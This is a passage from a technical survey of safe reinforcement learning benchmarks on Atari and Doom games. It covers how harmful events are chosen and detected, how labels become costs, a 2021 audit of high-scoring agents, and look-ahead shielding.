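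Overheating the gun has the same penalty in the game as any other death. Giacobbe and Kroening still label it separately because avoiding it is a distinct task, and an easier one than staying alive. An agent may have no good options under heavy fire, but it can prevent overheating just by not shooting.

A property is *minimal* if an agent has to satisfy it to score at least 10% of the human reference level. This criterion measures basic skill, not foresight. In Bowling, missing every pin violates a minimal property, since a player who keeps doing it scores almost nothing. The property isn't shallow, because the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of video frames before the ball reaches the end of the lane.

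| Event | Effect on the score | Last chance to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating in Assault | Costs a life | Just before |
| Missing every pin in Bowling | No points for the throw | Hundreds of frames before |
| Entering the forbidden zone in Pong | None | Just before |
| Shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders | None at the time | Just before |
| Dying on Level 1 of Road Runner | Can raise it | Usually just before |
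| Punching a monkey in Kangaroo | Raises it | Just before |

Failures are easier to interpret when the harmful event is shallow, meaning that it soon follows the action that causes it. Poor long-range planning can't explain why an agent keeps overheating its gun, but an agent that keeps missing the bowling pins may not have connected the throw with its much later result. However, a benchmark made up entirely of shallow events would favour methods that look only a few frames ahead, and many real accidents begin earlier than that. Saunders and colleagues note that driving has both shallow and delayed events.

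### Harm or poor play

Giacobbe and Kroening's second property for Bowling marks any failure to score a strike as unsafe. Under this rule, a player who knocks down nine pins with every throw is as unsafe as one who hits nothing. Most people would say the first player is decent at bowling and neither has done any harm.

Seaquest has a less obvious case. The submarine has to surface for oxygen, and surfacing with a rescued diver on board earns points and refills the tank. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) still counts surfacing with a diver as unsafe if the submarine has plenty of oxygen and fewer than the six divers it needs for a bonus, because surfacing early makes the game "unnecessarily harder". That is a strategic reason, whereas the other events the rule covers, enemy hits and running out of oxygen, look much more like accidents.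 The paper reports one total for all of them, so a lower total could mean fewer collisions or that the agent has learned to time its trips to the surface.

In Space Invaders, a rule against shooting the barriers may forbid good play. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a player can shoot a narrow slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. Their agent did not appear to use this tactic, and blocking it did not hurt the agent's performance, but it might have hurt a stronger agent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the barriers in one of their modified games. Agents trained and tested without barriers averaged 1,181 points, compared with 724 for agents trained and tested on the original game. The barriers stop the player's shots as well as the enemy's, so they may get in the way of scoring. The comparison is only suggestive, because each average comes from three training runs and removing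 the barriers changes the game in other ways too.

Excluding a legitimate tactic doesn't make this a bad rule, because safety rules often forbid things that work. If the barriers stood for buildings with people inside, nobody would accept the slit as a reason to shoot at them. A designer who wants to protect the barriers but can tolerate one slit could set the cost limit at a few shots per game instead of zero.

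One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the designer would still object to the event if it raised the final score. The answer can be yes for the barriers and for punching monkeys. It is presumably no for early surfacing, because the only complaint was that it makes the game harder. Nobody would mind a missed strike that won the game. Saunders and colleagues similarly distinguish *sub-optimal* from *catastrophic* actions. Driving slowly is tolerable while a car is learning, but hitting pedestrians is unacceptable from the start.

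All this supports a broader objection that safety labels in Atari measure competence rather than safety. Losing lives, overheating and getting knocked out all happen to the player, and a good player avoids them anyway. Giacobbe and Kroening conjecture that satisfying their safety properties helps an agent score well, and in their tests safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69. If the two always moved together, a separate cost would add no information beyond the score.

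Giacobbe and Kroening accept that their choice of properties is subjective, but argue that a highly reliable and robust agent should satisfy all of them at all times. Atari scores are averages, so an agent can score very well and still make elementary mistakes in some games. Where safety is critical, the worst case matters too. This is a good argument for counting overheated guns, since an agent that can easily avoid the event but sometimes doesn't is unreliable in a way that its average score may not show. The argument is much weaker for missed strikes. Giacobbe and Kroening say that some of their properties require near-perfect play, and an agent that violates one of those probably isn't good enough at the game.

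### Checks for choosing an event

Before adopting an event, a designer can check whether an agent trained only on the score triggers it often. If the agent rarely does, a safety method has little to improve. The catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues chose all pass this check. It also helps if the event can happen early in the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge is fatal, they estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and it can't record any falls in a room until it gets there.

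A safe agent must also be able to score. Tomilin and colleagues designed the Doom tasks in *HASARD* so that an agent can always avoid the costs, and they trained agents both with and without regard to cost. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies while neutral characters move around nearby. On the easiest level, an agent that ignored costs earned 78.6 points with a cost of 41.1. The most consistent of the safe methods earned 43.3, or 45% less, with a cost of 5.0. In Armament Burden, where heavier weapons are worth more but can overload the agent, the same method earned only 7% less than the agent that ignored costs, though the limit was much looser and allowed almost half of that agent's cost. In both tasks a safe agent can still do well, but reducing the cost lowers its reward.

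Finally, playing well shouldn't be enough to avoid the event. A designer can test this by training an agent on the score alone and recording the cost as the agent improves. If the cost falls steadily towards zero as the score rises, it mostly measures skill. If the cost levels off or rises, better play won't remove the harm. Overheating the gun in Assault is a borderline case because the player loses a life, but Goodall and Belardinelli chose the game because strong agents trained only on reward still overheat the gun frequently.

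Punching monkeys seems to fit these standards very well, since agents do it often and it raises their score, but it's unclear whether an agent that doesn't punch can score. Delfosse and colleagues made a version of Kangaroo with no monkeys or falling coconuts, leaving the climb as the only danger. People found it much easier, averaging 12,200 points compared with 2,344 in the original. Agents trained on it for 10 million frames with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scored zero. If agents were trained this way, a benchmark that penalised punching might not distinguish a safe agent from one that had learned nothing.

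*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* suggests a remedy. Its agents, which base their decisions on named objects and the relations between them, could complete the level once they received an extra reward for getting closer to the joey. But this reward changes what the agent is trying to maximise. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that changes to a game can alter its objective or its best policy and make comparisons ambiguous. A benchmark that used the extra reward would therefore also need to report the original score.

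## How a harmful event is detected in the running game

Once a designer has chosen a harmful event, a program has to recognise it while the game runs. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues call this program a *labelling function*. It labels each state of the game safe or unsafe. Their functions read the life counter, the score or the picture on the screen, each of which takes more work than the one before.

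### Lives, score and pixels

It is easy to write a function that labels a state unsafe if ALE reports fewer lives than in the previous state, but the life count doesn't show how the player died.

In Boxing, changes in the score are enough to detect harm, because the player loses points only when the opponent lands a punch. The function adds up the negative rewards and labels the state unsafe when they total −100, which means 100 hits. It ignores positive rewards because the agent's own punches would offset the hits it takes. The function should also read the reward on every frame, because if the software first adds up the rewards of four frames, a punch landed and a punch taken in that time cancel out.

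Detecting overheating in Assault requires the screen image, because the life counter drops in the same way for any death. The detection function has to check the heat bar in the lower right of the screen for particular colours in particular places. Other functions that use the screen image track moving objects. Freeway also needs an image-based function, because a hit changes neither the score nor the number of lives. Giacobbe and colleagues' rule for Freeway is that the chicken, which they call a "duck", avoids the cars.

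Atari graphics are simple enough for such checks to run in real time, but Giacobbe and colleagues found that pixel rules took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) describe several ways such rules can fail in their paper on *OCAtari*, a system that lists the objects in each frame. Colour alone may not identify an object. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score digits share a colour, so the program also has to know where on the screen each can appear. Objects that blink or pass behind others, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, vanish from the picture while they are still in the game, so a pixel rule can miss a collision with one. In Space Invaders, a pixel rule can mistake an exploded object for a live one and raise a false alarm.

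### Reading and editing the console's memory

The console's 128 bytes of memory hold much of the information that a pixel rule is meant to reconstruct. Giacobbe and colleagues considered reading the memory directly but decided against it because the bytes were hard to interpret correctly, even for simple properties. *OCAtari* gives examples of this difficulty. Some games pack an object's type, orientation and offset into a single byte. Kangaroo stores the player's height partly as a category instead of a number of pixels. In other cases, a stored position matches the screen only after the program adds an offset.

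To decode the memory, Delfosse and colleagues had people, trained agents or random players play each game while a pixel-based program tracked the objects. They then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each of the 128 bytes. They could also change a byte and see what happened on the screen. For 44 games, this produced a program that turns the memory into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. It runs about 50 times faster than the pixel-based program and doesn't lose objects that blink.

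With such a list, a collision rule only has to compare positions, but the positions aren't always exact enough. Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory-based lists against the pixel-based ones and counted a match if an object's centre was within five pixels. On seven games, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious objects, was 94 per cent. An error of five pixels could turn a near miss into a hit in Freeway, where the chicken is six pixels wide, though it may not matter to an agent learning to follow a ball.

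In many games, the picture freezes briefly after the player dies while the memory stays unchanged, so a collision rule could keep detecting contact. Fixed scenery, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, isn't stored in memory, so a designer who wants to count contact with walls has to enter their positions by hand.

A program can also change a game by overwriting bytes whose meaning is known, as *HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, does. In Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Another group of bytes controls how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line. Finding the right byte takes care. Pong, for example, stores the position of the opponent's paddle twice and overwrites any change to one of the copies. *HackAtari* began with 50 variations on 16 games and had more than 224 variations on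 over 33 games by the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

*HackAtari* also accepts reward functions written by users. The example for Skiing reads byte 107, which counts down from 32 as the skier passes through gates, and returns 100 whenever the number changes. A labelling function could detect harmful events in the same way. But *HackAtari* replaces the game's own reward with the result, so a harm detector added this way would change what the agent maximises.

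### JAXtari

With *JAXtari*, researchers no longer have to decode memory. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote its games from scratch in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. The movement, collisions, scoring and endings are ordinary source code, and the original game program doesn't run. A labelling function can read any of the named values that make up a game's state, which in Freeway include the height of the chicken, the positions of the ten cars and the score.

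Researchers can change the games in two ways. *Internal modifications* replace parts of a game's rules, such as enemy speed, gravity or the collision test, before the software compiles the game, so they run as part of it. *Post-step modifications* edit the state after each step without changing the rules. They can move an object, hide a value, change the reward or end the game.

Delfosse and colleagues show both ways of removing the monkeys from Kangaroo. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step version lets the game update the monkeys as usual, then clears them from the state at every step. In both versions, a researcher turns on a modification by naming it when creating the game, and can combine several (JAXAtari's *Basic Usage* page shows how).

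*HackAtari* can change only what the console keeps in memory, so it cannot change the ladders in Kangaroo. *JAXtari* can move them and can also add dangers that the original game lacked. One modification kills the kangaroo if she touches the bell. Another makes the skier in Skiing fall after hitting a mogul, a bump in the snow. A designer can therefore create a harmful event instead of searching for one in the original game.

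The software also runs each of 15 selected games at no less than one million steps a second on a single graphics processor. Of the ways of running the original games that Delfosse and colleagues tested, the two fastest reached at most 360,000 and 280,000 steps a second on a machine with 128 processor cores. Training an agent for 100 million steps takes an average of 32 minutes from pixels and 8 minutes from lists of objects. In safety tests, the speed helps most with rare events. A game of Freeway lasts 8,192 frames, so at a million frames a second, a thousand games take about eight seconds, not counting the time the agent takes to choose actions.

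However, the games are imitations, and collision counts depend on small details. Delfosse and colleagues had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and a second compare those rules with the code. People then checked the results and played the originals alongside the new versions. In Frostbite, the second model flagged an undocumented rule about reversing the ice floes, and people confirmed that the original game has it. Agents also learned at similar rates in both versions. Delfosse and colleagues still warn that timing and collision handling may differ slightly. A collision box one pixel too wide would probably have little effect on learning but could change the number of hits. Costs measured in *JAXtari* therefore aren't directly comparable with costs measured in ALE.

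### Trained agents in modified games

Delfosse and colleagues used the modifications to test what agents had learned. They trained agents with PPO on the 15 unmodified games, then ran them on modified versions without further training. Their measure, the *performance change*, compares the agent's advantage over a random player in the two versions of a game:

$$PC = \frac{A_{\text{mod}} - A_{\text{org}}}{|A_{\text{org}}|}$$

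A is the trained agent's score minus a random player's, in the modified (mod) or original (org) game. A value of 0 means the agent has kept its whole advantage over random play, and −1 means it has lost all of it.

The change was negative for most combinations of game and modification, even where the modification made the game easier. In several games, changing only the pictures of the objects made an agent that learned from pixels fail.

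The earlier *HackAtari* tests indicate the size of the effect in Freeway. PPO agents averaged 31.4 crossings in the original game, 24.6 when all the cars were black and 20.4 when they all moved at the same speed. If a random player never gets across, performance changed by about −0.22 and −0.35. The modified games weren't harder to learn, since agents trained on them averaged 32.7 and 29.1 crossings. People did better with black cars than in the original, averaging 29.3 crossings instead of 21.7, and slightly better when the cars moved at the same speed.

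The drop in crossings could mean that black cars hit the chicken more often or that the agent just spent longer waiting, and a separate count of hits would show which. The detector can also fail for the same reason as the agent. A pixel rule that looks for the original colours would miss black cars, while a rule that compares positions would still work.

### Whether JAXtari has a cost channel

Although *JAXtari* has no dedicated cost field, its appendix lists many modifications that discourage harmful behaviour. They work by changing the reward:

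| Game | Behaviour | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Getting too close to a car | −1 |
| Phoenix | Firing a shot | −50 |
| Bank Heist | Destroying a police car with dynamite | −500 |
| Kangaroo | Punching a monkey | Negative, size not given |

These penalties are fixed and have the problems already described. The standard training setup in *JAXtari* also clips rewards, so penalties of 50 and 500, on their own, would both reach the agent as −1.

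The documentation does include a component that can report a cost, `MultiRewardWrapper`. According to JAXAtari's published source code, it takes a list of functions that compare the state before and after each step. It puts their results in the step's information field as `all_rewards` and leaves the game's reward unchanged. A second component logs each signal's total over an episode, separately from the reward. The software calls these signals rewards, but any of the functions could return a cost.

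### A wrapper for Freeway

A *wrapper* is code that sits between the game and the agent and can add to what the game returns. The pseudocode wrapper below adds a cost to Freeway, using the names and sizes from JAXAtari's source code for the game.

```
function step(state, action):
    observation, new_state, _, done, info = game.step(state, action)

    reward = new_state.score - state.score

    chicken = box(x=44, y=new_state.chicken_y, width=6, height=8)
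    cost = 0
    for each (x, y) in new_state.cars:
        if overlap(chicken, box(x, y, width=8, height=10)):
            cost = 1

    info["cost"] = cost
    return observation, new_state, reward, done, info
```

The chicken only moves up and down, so its horizontal position is always 44. Two boxes overlap if they share any area. The reward is still the change in score, and an agent that ignores the information field trains exactly as it would in the unmodified game.

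The wrapper's rule differs slightly from the game's. The game trims one pixel from each side of the chicken before testing for a collision, so the wrapper can report contact slightly earlier. In the slowest lanes, where cars move one pixel every five frames, the difference is five frames.

The designer could avoid this mismatch by reading the game's own record of collisions. Although Freeway has no lives, the state contains a value called `lives_lost`, which goes up by one at each hit. Another value, `cooldown`, jumps to 52 when a car hits the chicken and then counts down, but it also rises after a successful crossing, when the game briefly holds the chicken still. A cost based on any rise in `cooldown` would therefore count every point scored as a harmful event.

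### Counting a collision that lasts 12 frames

Suppose the chicken and a car overlap for 12 frames in a row, or a fifth of a second. The total cost of this one collision is 12, 3 or 1, depending on how the software counts.

A collision that lasts 12 frames counts as 12 if the software tests for overlap on every frame and adds up the results. It counts as 3 if the software tests only once per decision, at a frame skip of four, because any 12 consecutive frames include exactly three on which a decision ends. It counts as 1 if the software records only the start of the contact. With the limit of three per game used earlier, a single collision puts the agent far over the limit under the first method, uses up the whole allowance under the second, and leaves room for two more collisions under the third.

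A designer can switch between these methods by accident. When JAXAtari's standard wrappers skip frames, they sum `all_rewards` over the four frames but keep only the last frame's value for most other entries in the information field. If the Freeway wrapper above runs inside them, its `cost` entry totals 3. Passing the same overlap test to `MultiRewardWrapper` instead gives a total of 12.

A designer who tries to fix the count by having the wrapper set `cost` to 1 only on the first frame of each contact can make it worse. The frame-skipping code discards that 1 unless it falls on the last of the four frames, so about three-quarters of all hits go uncounted. Passing the increase in `lives_lost` to `MultiRewardWrapper` avoids this and gives a total of 1.

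For Freeway, counting each collision once makes the most sense. A slow car can stay in contact with the chicken for longer than a fast one, so counting frames would tend to make slow cars look more harmful. Counting frames is better for harms that build up over time, such as standing on lava in the Doom tasks.

A detection rule must define what counts as one collision. After a hit, the game pushes the chicken back by up to 24 pixels, or one and a half lanes, which can carry it into another car. The game registers no new collisions for 52 frames after a hit, so it counts one collision where a rule that counts each new overlap would count two.

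The end-of-episode signal can also distort the total cost. By default, JAXAtari's standard wrapper signals the end of a training episode whenever `lives_lost` goes up, even though the game continues. If a program adds up the cost until that signal, no episode of Freeway can contain more than one hit, and a limit of three would have no effect. To get the cost of a whole game, the designer has to turn this setting off or use `env_done`, a separate entry in the information field that marks the real end of the game.

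## Whether high-scoring agents avoid the labelled harms

Researchers can also use a labelling function to check agents that others have already trained. Giacobbe and Kroening, with Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and Hjalmar Wijk, did this in 2021 for agents trained only on the score. Theirs still seems to be the broadest test of whether agents that play Atari games well also play them safely.

### How the audit worked

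The researchers ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each was among the top five. Of the top performers, they kept A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow, which date from 2016 to 2018, because trained agents with benchmark results were available for them. They added the older DQN for comparison. Counting different implementations separately, they had seven agents. They checked each one against 43 safety properties, which cover 31 games according to the paper's introduction and 30 according to a later section.

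Each agent started each game from 30 positions, which the researchers created by leaving the joystick alone for a different number of steps before the agent took over. They didn't use sticky actions, so each starting position led to only one possible run. They followed each run to its end, with games shortened to five minutes, and recorded the total reward, whether an unsafe state occurred and how long it took to appear.

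This design eliminates sampling error for those 30 starting positions. The results are less informative about games with sticky actions, where one starting position can lead to a huge number of different runs, so an agent that passed the audit might fail there.

A single unsafe state made a run unsafe, and an agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe. This amounts to a cost limit of zero on every run. An agent that overheats its gun once in five minutes fails just as one that overheats it 20 times does, so the audit counts safe runs but doesn't measure the amount of harm.

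### What the agents did

Seven agents and 43 properties make 301 combinations. The agent satisfied the property in 72 of them, or 24%.

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| All seven agents violated it | 24 |
| Some agents satisfied it and others didn't | 15 |
| All seven agents satisfied it | 4 |

Every agent satisfied four of the properties, and three of those are minimal, meaning that an agent has to satisfy them to score much. Giacobbe and Kroening explain the agents' success on these three as a side effect of training, because an agent that learns to make progress in a game also learns whatever that progress requires.

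The agents' failures didn't always match what people find difficult. Some agents got through all their runs of a game without losing a life, which is hard for people. Yet all seven agents overheated the gun in Assault, which is easy to avoid. In individual runs, some agents handled complicated, risky situations correctly but sometimes failed in simple ones. These agents seemed to have the necessary skill but not apply it reliably.

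IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. Two implementations of DQN also differed noticeably in safety, so a user can't tell how safe an agent is just from the algorithm that trained it.

The paper's results contradict its conclusion that violations are relatively rare and that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time. DQN had no safe runs on at least 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none on at least 21. In most combinations of agent and property, either all 30 runs were safe or none were, so a more lenient pass mark, such as 25 safe runs out of 30, would have changed few of the results.

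The choice of properties probably matters more than the pass mark. The 43 properties include feats of skill, such as bowling only strikes, as well as events that look more like harm. The total of 24 universal violations is therefore a poor estimate of how dangerous the agents were, and the overheated gun is better evidence.

### Why a good score is a poor safety check

Across the audit, reward and the share of safe runs had a correlation of 0.69. This is consistent with the many violations, because a correlation measures whether two quantities rise together, regardless of how high either one gets.

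Suppose three agents score 20, 50 and 80 points, and 10%, 25% and 40% of their runs are safe. The correlation between score and safety is 1, since each 30-point rise in score comes with a 15-percentage-point rise in safe runs. But the highest-scoring agent still does something unsafe in 60% of its runs.

The score can therefore help in guessing which of two agents is safer, but it can't show whether either is safe enough. Even that guess is unreliable when the correlation is 0.69, because a linear relationship of that strength accounts for only about half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

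The correlation also doesn't show that safe play raises the score, because better training may both raise an agent's score and reduce its mistakes. To test whether safety itself raises the score, a researcher would have to make an agent safer without changing anything else about it. The second part of Giacobbe and Kroening's study came close to this.

### A shield that looks five steps ahead

They built a shield, a program that sits between the agent and the game and replaces actions that would lead to harm. It relies on ALE's ability to save a game and return to it later. Before each move, the shield looks H steps into the future:

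1. The agent ranks its available actions. In Freeway, it might prefer up, then stay, then down.
2. The shield saves the game and simulates the preferred action, followed by whatever the agent would do next, until it has simulated H steps. The labelling function checks every state along the way.
3. If all the states are safe, the shield restores the saved game and lets the agent take the action.
4. If one is unsafe, the shield goes back and tries other ways of continuing after the same first action. One safe continuation is enough to allow it.
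5. If no continuation is safe, the shield forbids the action and tests the agent's next preference.
6. If it has to forbid every action, the agent takes its original choice after all.

The agent needs no further training, and it keeps control whenever its own plan is safe.

With n actions available at each step, looking H steps ahead can require checking up to n^H sequences. With all 18 joystick actions, that is 5,832 sequences for three steps, about 1.9 million for five and about 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually checks far fewer, since unsafe states are uncommon and the agent's own plan is often safe. It also stores unsafe sequences from one move to the next. These savings are smallest when danger is close and most continuations are unsafe.

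Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield on DQN and IQN, looking five steps ahead (H = 5). With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties, where harm soon follows the action that causes it. Looking three steps ahead was enough to stop agents from violating the simple properties. The shield also led the agents to satisfy some harder properties that they had almost satisfied without it.

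Looking ahead made no difference to 26 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN, which were still violated in every run. In Bowling, for example, avoiding a miss of every pin requires predicting it at the throw, hundreds of frames earlier. Even with only three actions, looking 100 steps ahead could mean checking about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences.

A short look-ahead can also let an agent reach a position where it can no longer avoid harm. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot on a grid, where stepping onto a conveyor belt carries it into acid. A shield that checks two squares ahead lets the robot step onto the belt because the acid is still out of range. By the time the acid is within range, the robot can't get off.

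The shield has two other weaknesses. It needs a perfect simulator, which is available for an Atari game but not for most real-world machines. (Goodall and Belardinelli later built a shield that uses a learned model of the game instead.) It also uses the same labelling functions as the audit, so if the function for Freeway missed some collisions, the shield would allow them and the audit would still record the runs as safe.

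The shielded agents were safer but earned only slightly more reward on average. Satisfying the properties seems to help an agent's score less than Giacobbe and Kroening conjectured, at least for properties that a short look-ahead can enforce. They suggest that this small gain explains the violations.

### Partial retests on newer agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the audit on newer agents with all 43 properties. This leaves a large gap, because the audit didn't include agents from 2020 that, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, already outscored people in every Atari game. Stronger agents might satisfy more of the properties that demand skilled play, but there is less reason to expect improvement on harms that barely affect the score.

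Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closest to a retest, using the 2021 labels in five games. Three of its agents trained on the score alone: IQN, Rainbow and the newer DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The table gives each agent's best episode score, then its total violations over 10 million training steps.

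| Game | DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 / 18,745 | 9,959 / 24,462 | 9,632 / 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 188,363 | Did not converge |
| Enduro | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,375 / 129,012 | 2,383 / 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 / 427,476 | 51,600 / 284,909 | 59,500 / 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 / 73,641 | 34,150 / 53,516 | 1,900 / 67,101 |

In Assault, Enduro and Seaquest, the highest-scoring agent also had the fewest violations, as the 2021 correlation would suggest. In Kung-Fu Master, however, the lowest-scoring agent had the fewest violations. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, DreamerV3 and IQN tied for the best score, but DreamerV3 broke the rules about stepping out of bounds and shooting too early more than four times as often as IQN.

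These figures are rougher than the audit's. Each comes from a single training run, and the violation counts include all the mistakes the agent made while it was still learning to play. The best score also comes from one episode, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent normally played.

Goodall and Belardinelli ran a better-controlled test for *RECREG* in 2026, though only on Seaquest. They trained DreamerV3 five times on the score alone and measured it against two rules. The first required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and avoid being hit. The second required it to surface within 30 steps (two seconds at their frame skip of four) of picking up a diver.

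The score-only agents had an average return of 2,440 in both comparisons, but they broke only one of the two rules much more often than agents with a shield. They broke the rule about oxygen and hits 5.3 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 4.4 for shielded agents, a difference small enough to be chance. They broke the 30-step rule 17.9 times per 10,000 steps, about seven times the shielded rate of 2.5.

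Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the rule about oxygen and hits closely matches ideal play. The 30-step rule doesn't, because the game gives a bonus for surfacing with six divers, which rewards staying down to collect more. This makes the 30-step rule more useful to a benchmark designer, even though breaking it is harder to see as a real harm.

Weak agents can fail even when a rule matches good play. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary PPO agent kept its oxygen above zero in only 19% of its Seaquest training episodes. It averaged 142 points, too few for the result to show much about high-scoring agents. Two agents trained with a cost never ran out of oxygen, but they averaged only about 20 points.

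All seven agents in the 2021 audit were trained on the score alone, without any information about the 43 properties. Their failures show what agents don't learn from the score, but they aren't evidence that training with costs would fail too. The correlation of 0.69 also applies only to agents trained this way, and it could weaken or turn negative in a group that included some trained to avoid harm.

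Outside Atari, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between reward and safety. In a small grid world with slippery tiles next to lava, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Other recent studies of Atari agents examine how the agents earn their scores, but don't label any harms. The 2025 experiments with modified games found that DQN, C51, i-DQN and IMPALA, like PPO, score lower when the games are changed. In Pong, for instance, agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. An agent that relies on such a shortcut might also avoid a harm for the wrong reason, and a record of no harms in the original game wouldn't reveal this.

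Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to identify the moments when an agent most needs supervision. They define the criticality of a moment t as

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

where R is the discounted return from t onwards, π is the agent's normal policy and π′(t,n) is the same policy with its next n actions replaced by random ones. The *safety margin* is the number of random actions the agent could take before the expected loss exceeded a chosen tolerance. Calculating criticality directly means simulating many possible futures, so they estimate the margin from a quicker measure, such as how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. For an A3C agent playing Beamrider, a space shooter, 47% of losses came in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. A person who watched only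 those moments might prevent almost half of the losses.

The safety margin is based entirely on reward, so it can detect only harms that lower the score. For example, a few random moves could take a Pong agent into the forbidden zone of the earlier experiments, but if the ball was far away, the agent would lose no points and its margin would remain wide.

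## Turning a label into a cost: size, timing and history

A labelling function marks each state as safe or unsafe, and the designer must then turn that label into a number. The simplest cost, used so far for Freeway, is 1 when the harmful event happens and 0 at all other steps.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for keeping costs this plain. They worked with the games company Ubisoft on computer-controlled characters, and they wanted limits that a designer could set without running experiments first. If c is always 0 or 1, its average over N steps is just the share of steps on which the event occurs:

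$$\tilde{J}_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(s_i, a_i)$$

A limit of 0.01 then means "at most 1% of the time" in any game. A game of Freeway lasts 8,192 frames, or 2,048 decisions at a frame skip of four, so a 1% limit on contact with cars would allow contact on about 20 decisions. A designer can also reverse a 0/1 cost c by replacing it with 1 − c. This turns "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" into "look away at most 10% of the time", and the training algorithm needs no other change.

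A 0/1 cost doesn't show how bad the event was. It also gives the agent no warning, because a near miss has the same cost as being nowhere near danger. If the cost depends only on the current state, it can't cover a harm that consists of a sequence of moves.

### Costs that grow with the harm

Tomilin and colleagues grade costs in several ways in their Doom tasks. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave, and the cost is the health it loses by falling. A drop of up to 96 units does no damage, and every unit beyond that costs 0.1. One fall of 196 units costs 10, while two falls of 96 units cost nothing. The reward is 0.05 per unit of depth, so both descents earn almost the same reward (9.8 and 9.6).

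In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons, and the cost depends on how far it exceeds its carrying capacity and for how long. The cost is the excess weight as a fraction of capacity on steps when the agent picks up a weapon, and a tenth of that on other steps. An agent that goes 50% over capacity incurs a cost of 0.5 at the pick-up and 0.05 on each later step that it carries the load, for a total of 1 after ten such steps.

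Grading a cost means deciding what to measure, and it's easy to leave something out. In Collateral Damage, the cost formula counts the neutral characters the agent kills. A rocket that wounds three of them without killing any adds no cost, and on the easiest level each character can take 60 points of damage.

Some of the tasks also have strict versions without graded costs. Any overload in Armament Burden incurs a cost of 10, and touching lava in Volcanic Venture takes all the agent's health and ends the episode. These rules suit a harm that is unacceptable in any amount, but an agent one gram over capacity receives the same cost as one carrying twice its capacity.

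### One cost per harm

Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent blows up barrels, puts two harms into a single cost:

$$C(t) = n_t + 0.04\,(H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

Here n is the number of neutral characters killed at that step and H is the agent's health. The factor of 0.04 makes losing 25 points of health cost as much as killing one neutral character. The agent starts with 100 points, so losing all of them costs as much as killing four. Someone had to choose this weighting, and a reader who sees only the total cost can't tell which harm produced it.

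Reporting each harm as its own cost avoids having to decide how much one harm counts against another, but each cost then needs its own limit, and several limits are hard to satisfy at once. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in an arena under five rules, including staying off lava and not running out of energy. The agent could learn the task under any one of the rules, but under all five it obeyed the rules and never learned to reach the goal. It began to make progress when they added a sixth requirement, that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

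Fixed penalties worked even worse when there were several harms to avoid. With two rules, only 2 of 49 combinations of penalties produced an agent that obeyed every rule and played well, and with three rules, none of 343 did.

### Rules about sequences of moves

Some behaviour, such as an agent jerking repeatedly left and right, can't be recognised from a single frame. Eleanor Quint and colleagues dealt with such cases in *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019, revised 2020). They wrote each rule as a *regular expression*, a compact notation for patterns in a sequence of symbols, and ran it alongside the game as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads.

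The method has three parts. At each step, a *translation function* turns the game's state and the agent's action into one symbol. The *recogniser*, which is the automaton, reads the symbol and moves to its next state. If that state completes the forbidden pattern, the *cost assignment* adds a cost for the violation and the automaton starts again.

For the "no dithering" rule, the translation function simply passes on the action. The forbidden pattern is left, right, left, right, with nothing in between. The automaton's state records how much of the pattern the latest moves have matched:

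| Action | Pattern matched so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Right | Left, right | 0 |
| Right | None | 0 |
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Right | Left, right | 0 |
| Left | Left, right, left | 0 |
| Right | All four, so the automaton starts again | 1 |

The third action breaks the pattern, so the count resets to zero. An agent can therefore get around the rule by pausing for one step after every left-right pair, which lets it dither for the whole game at no cost.

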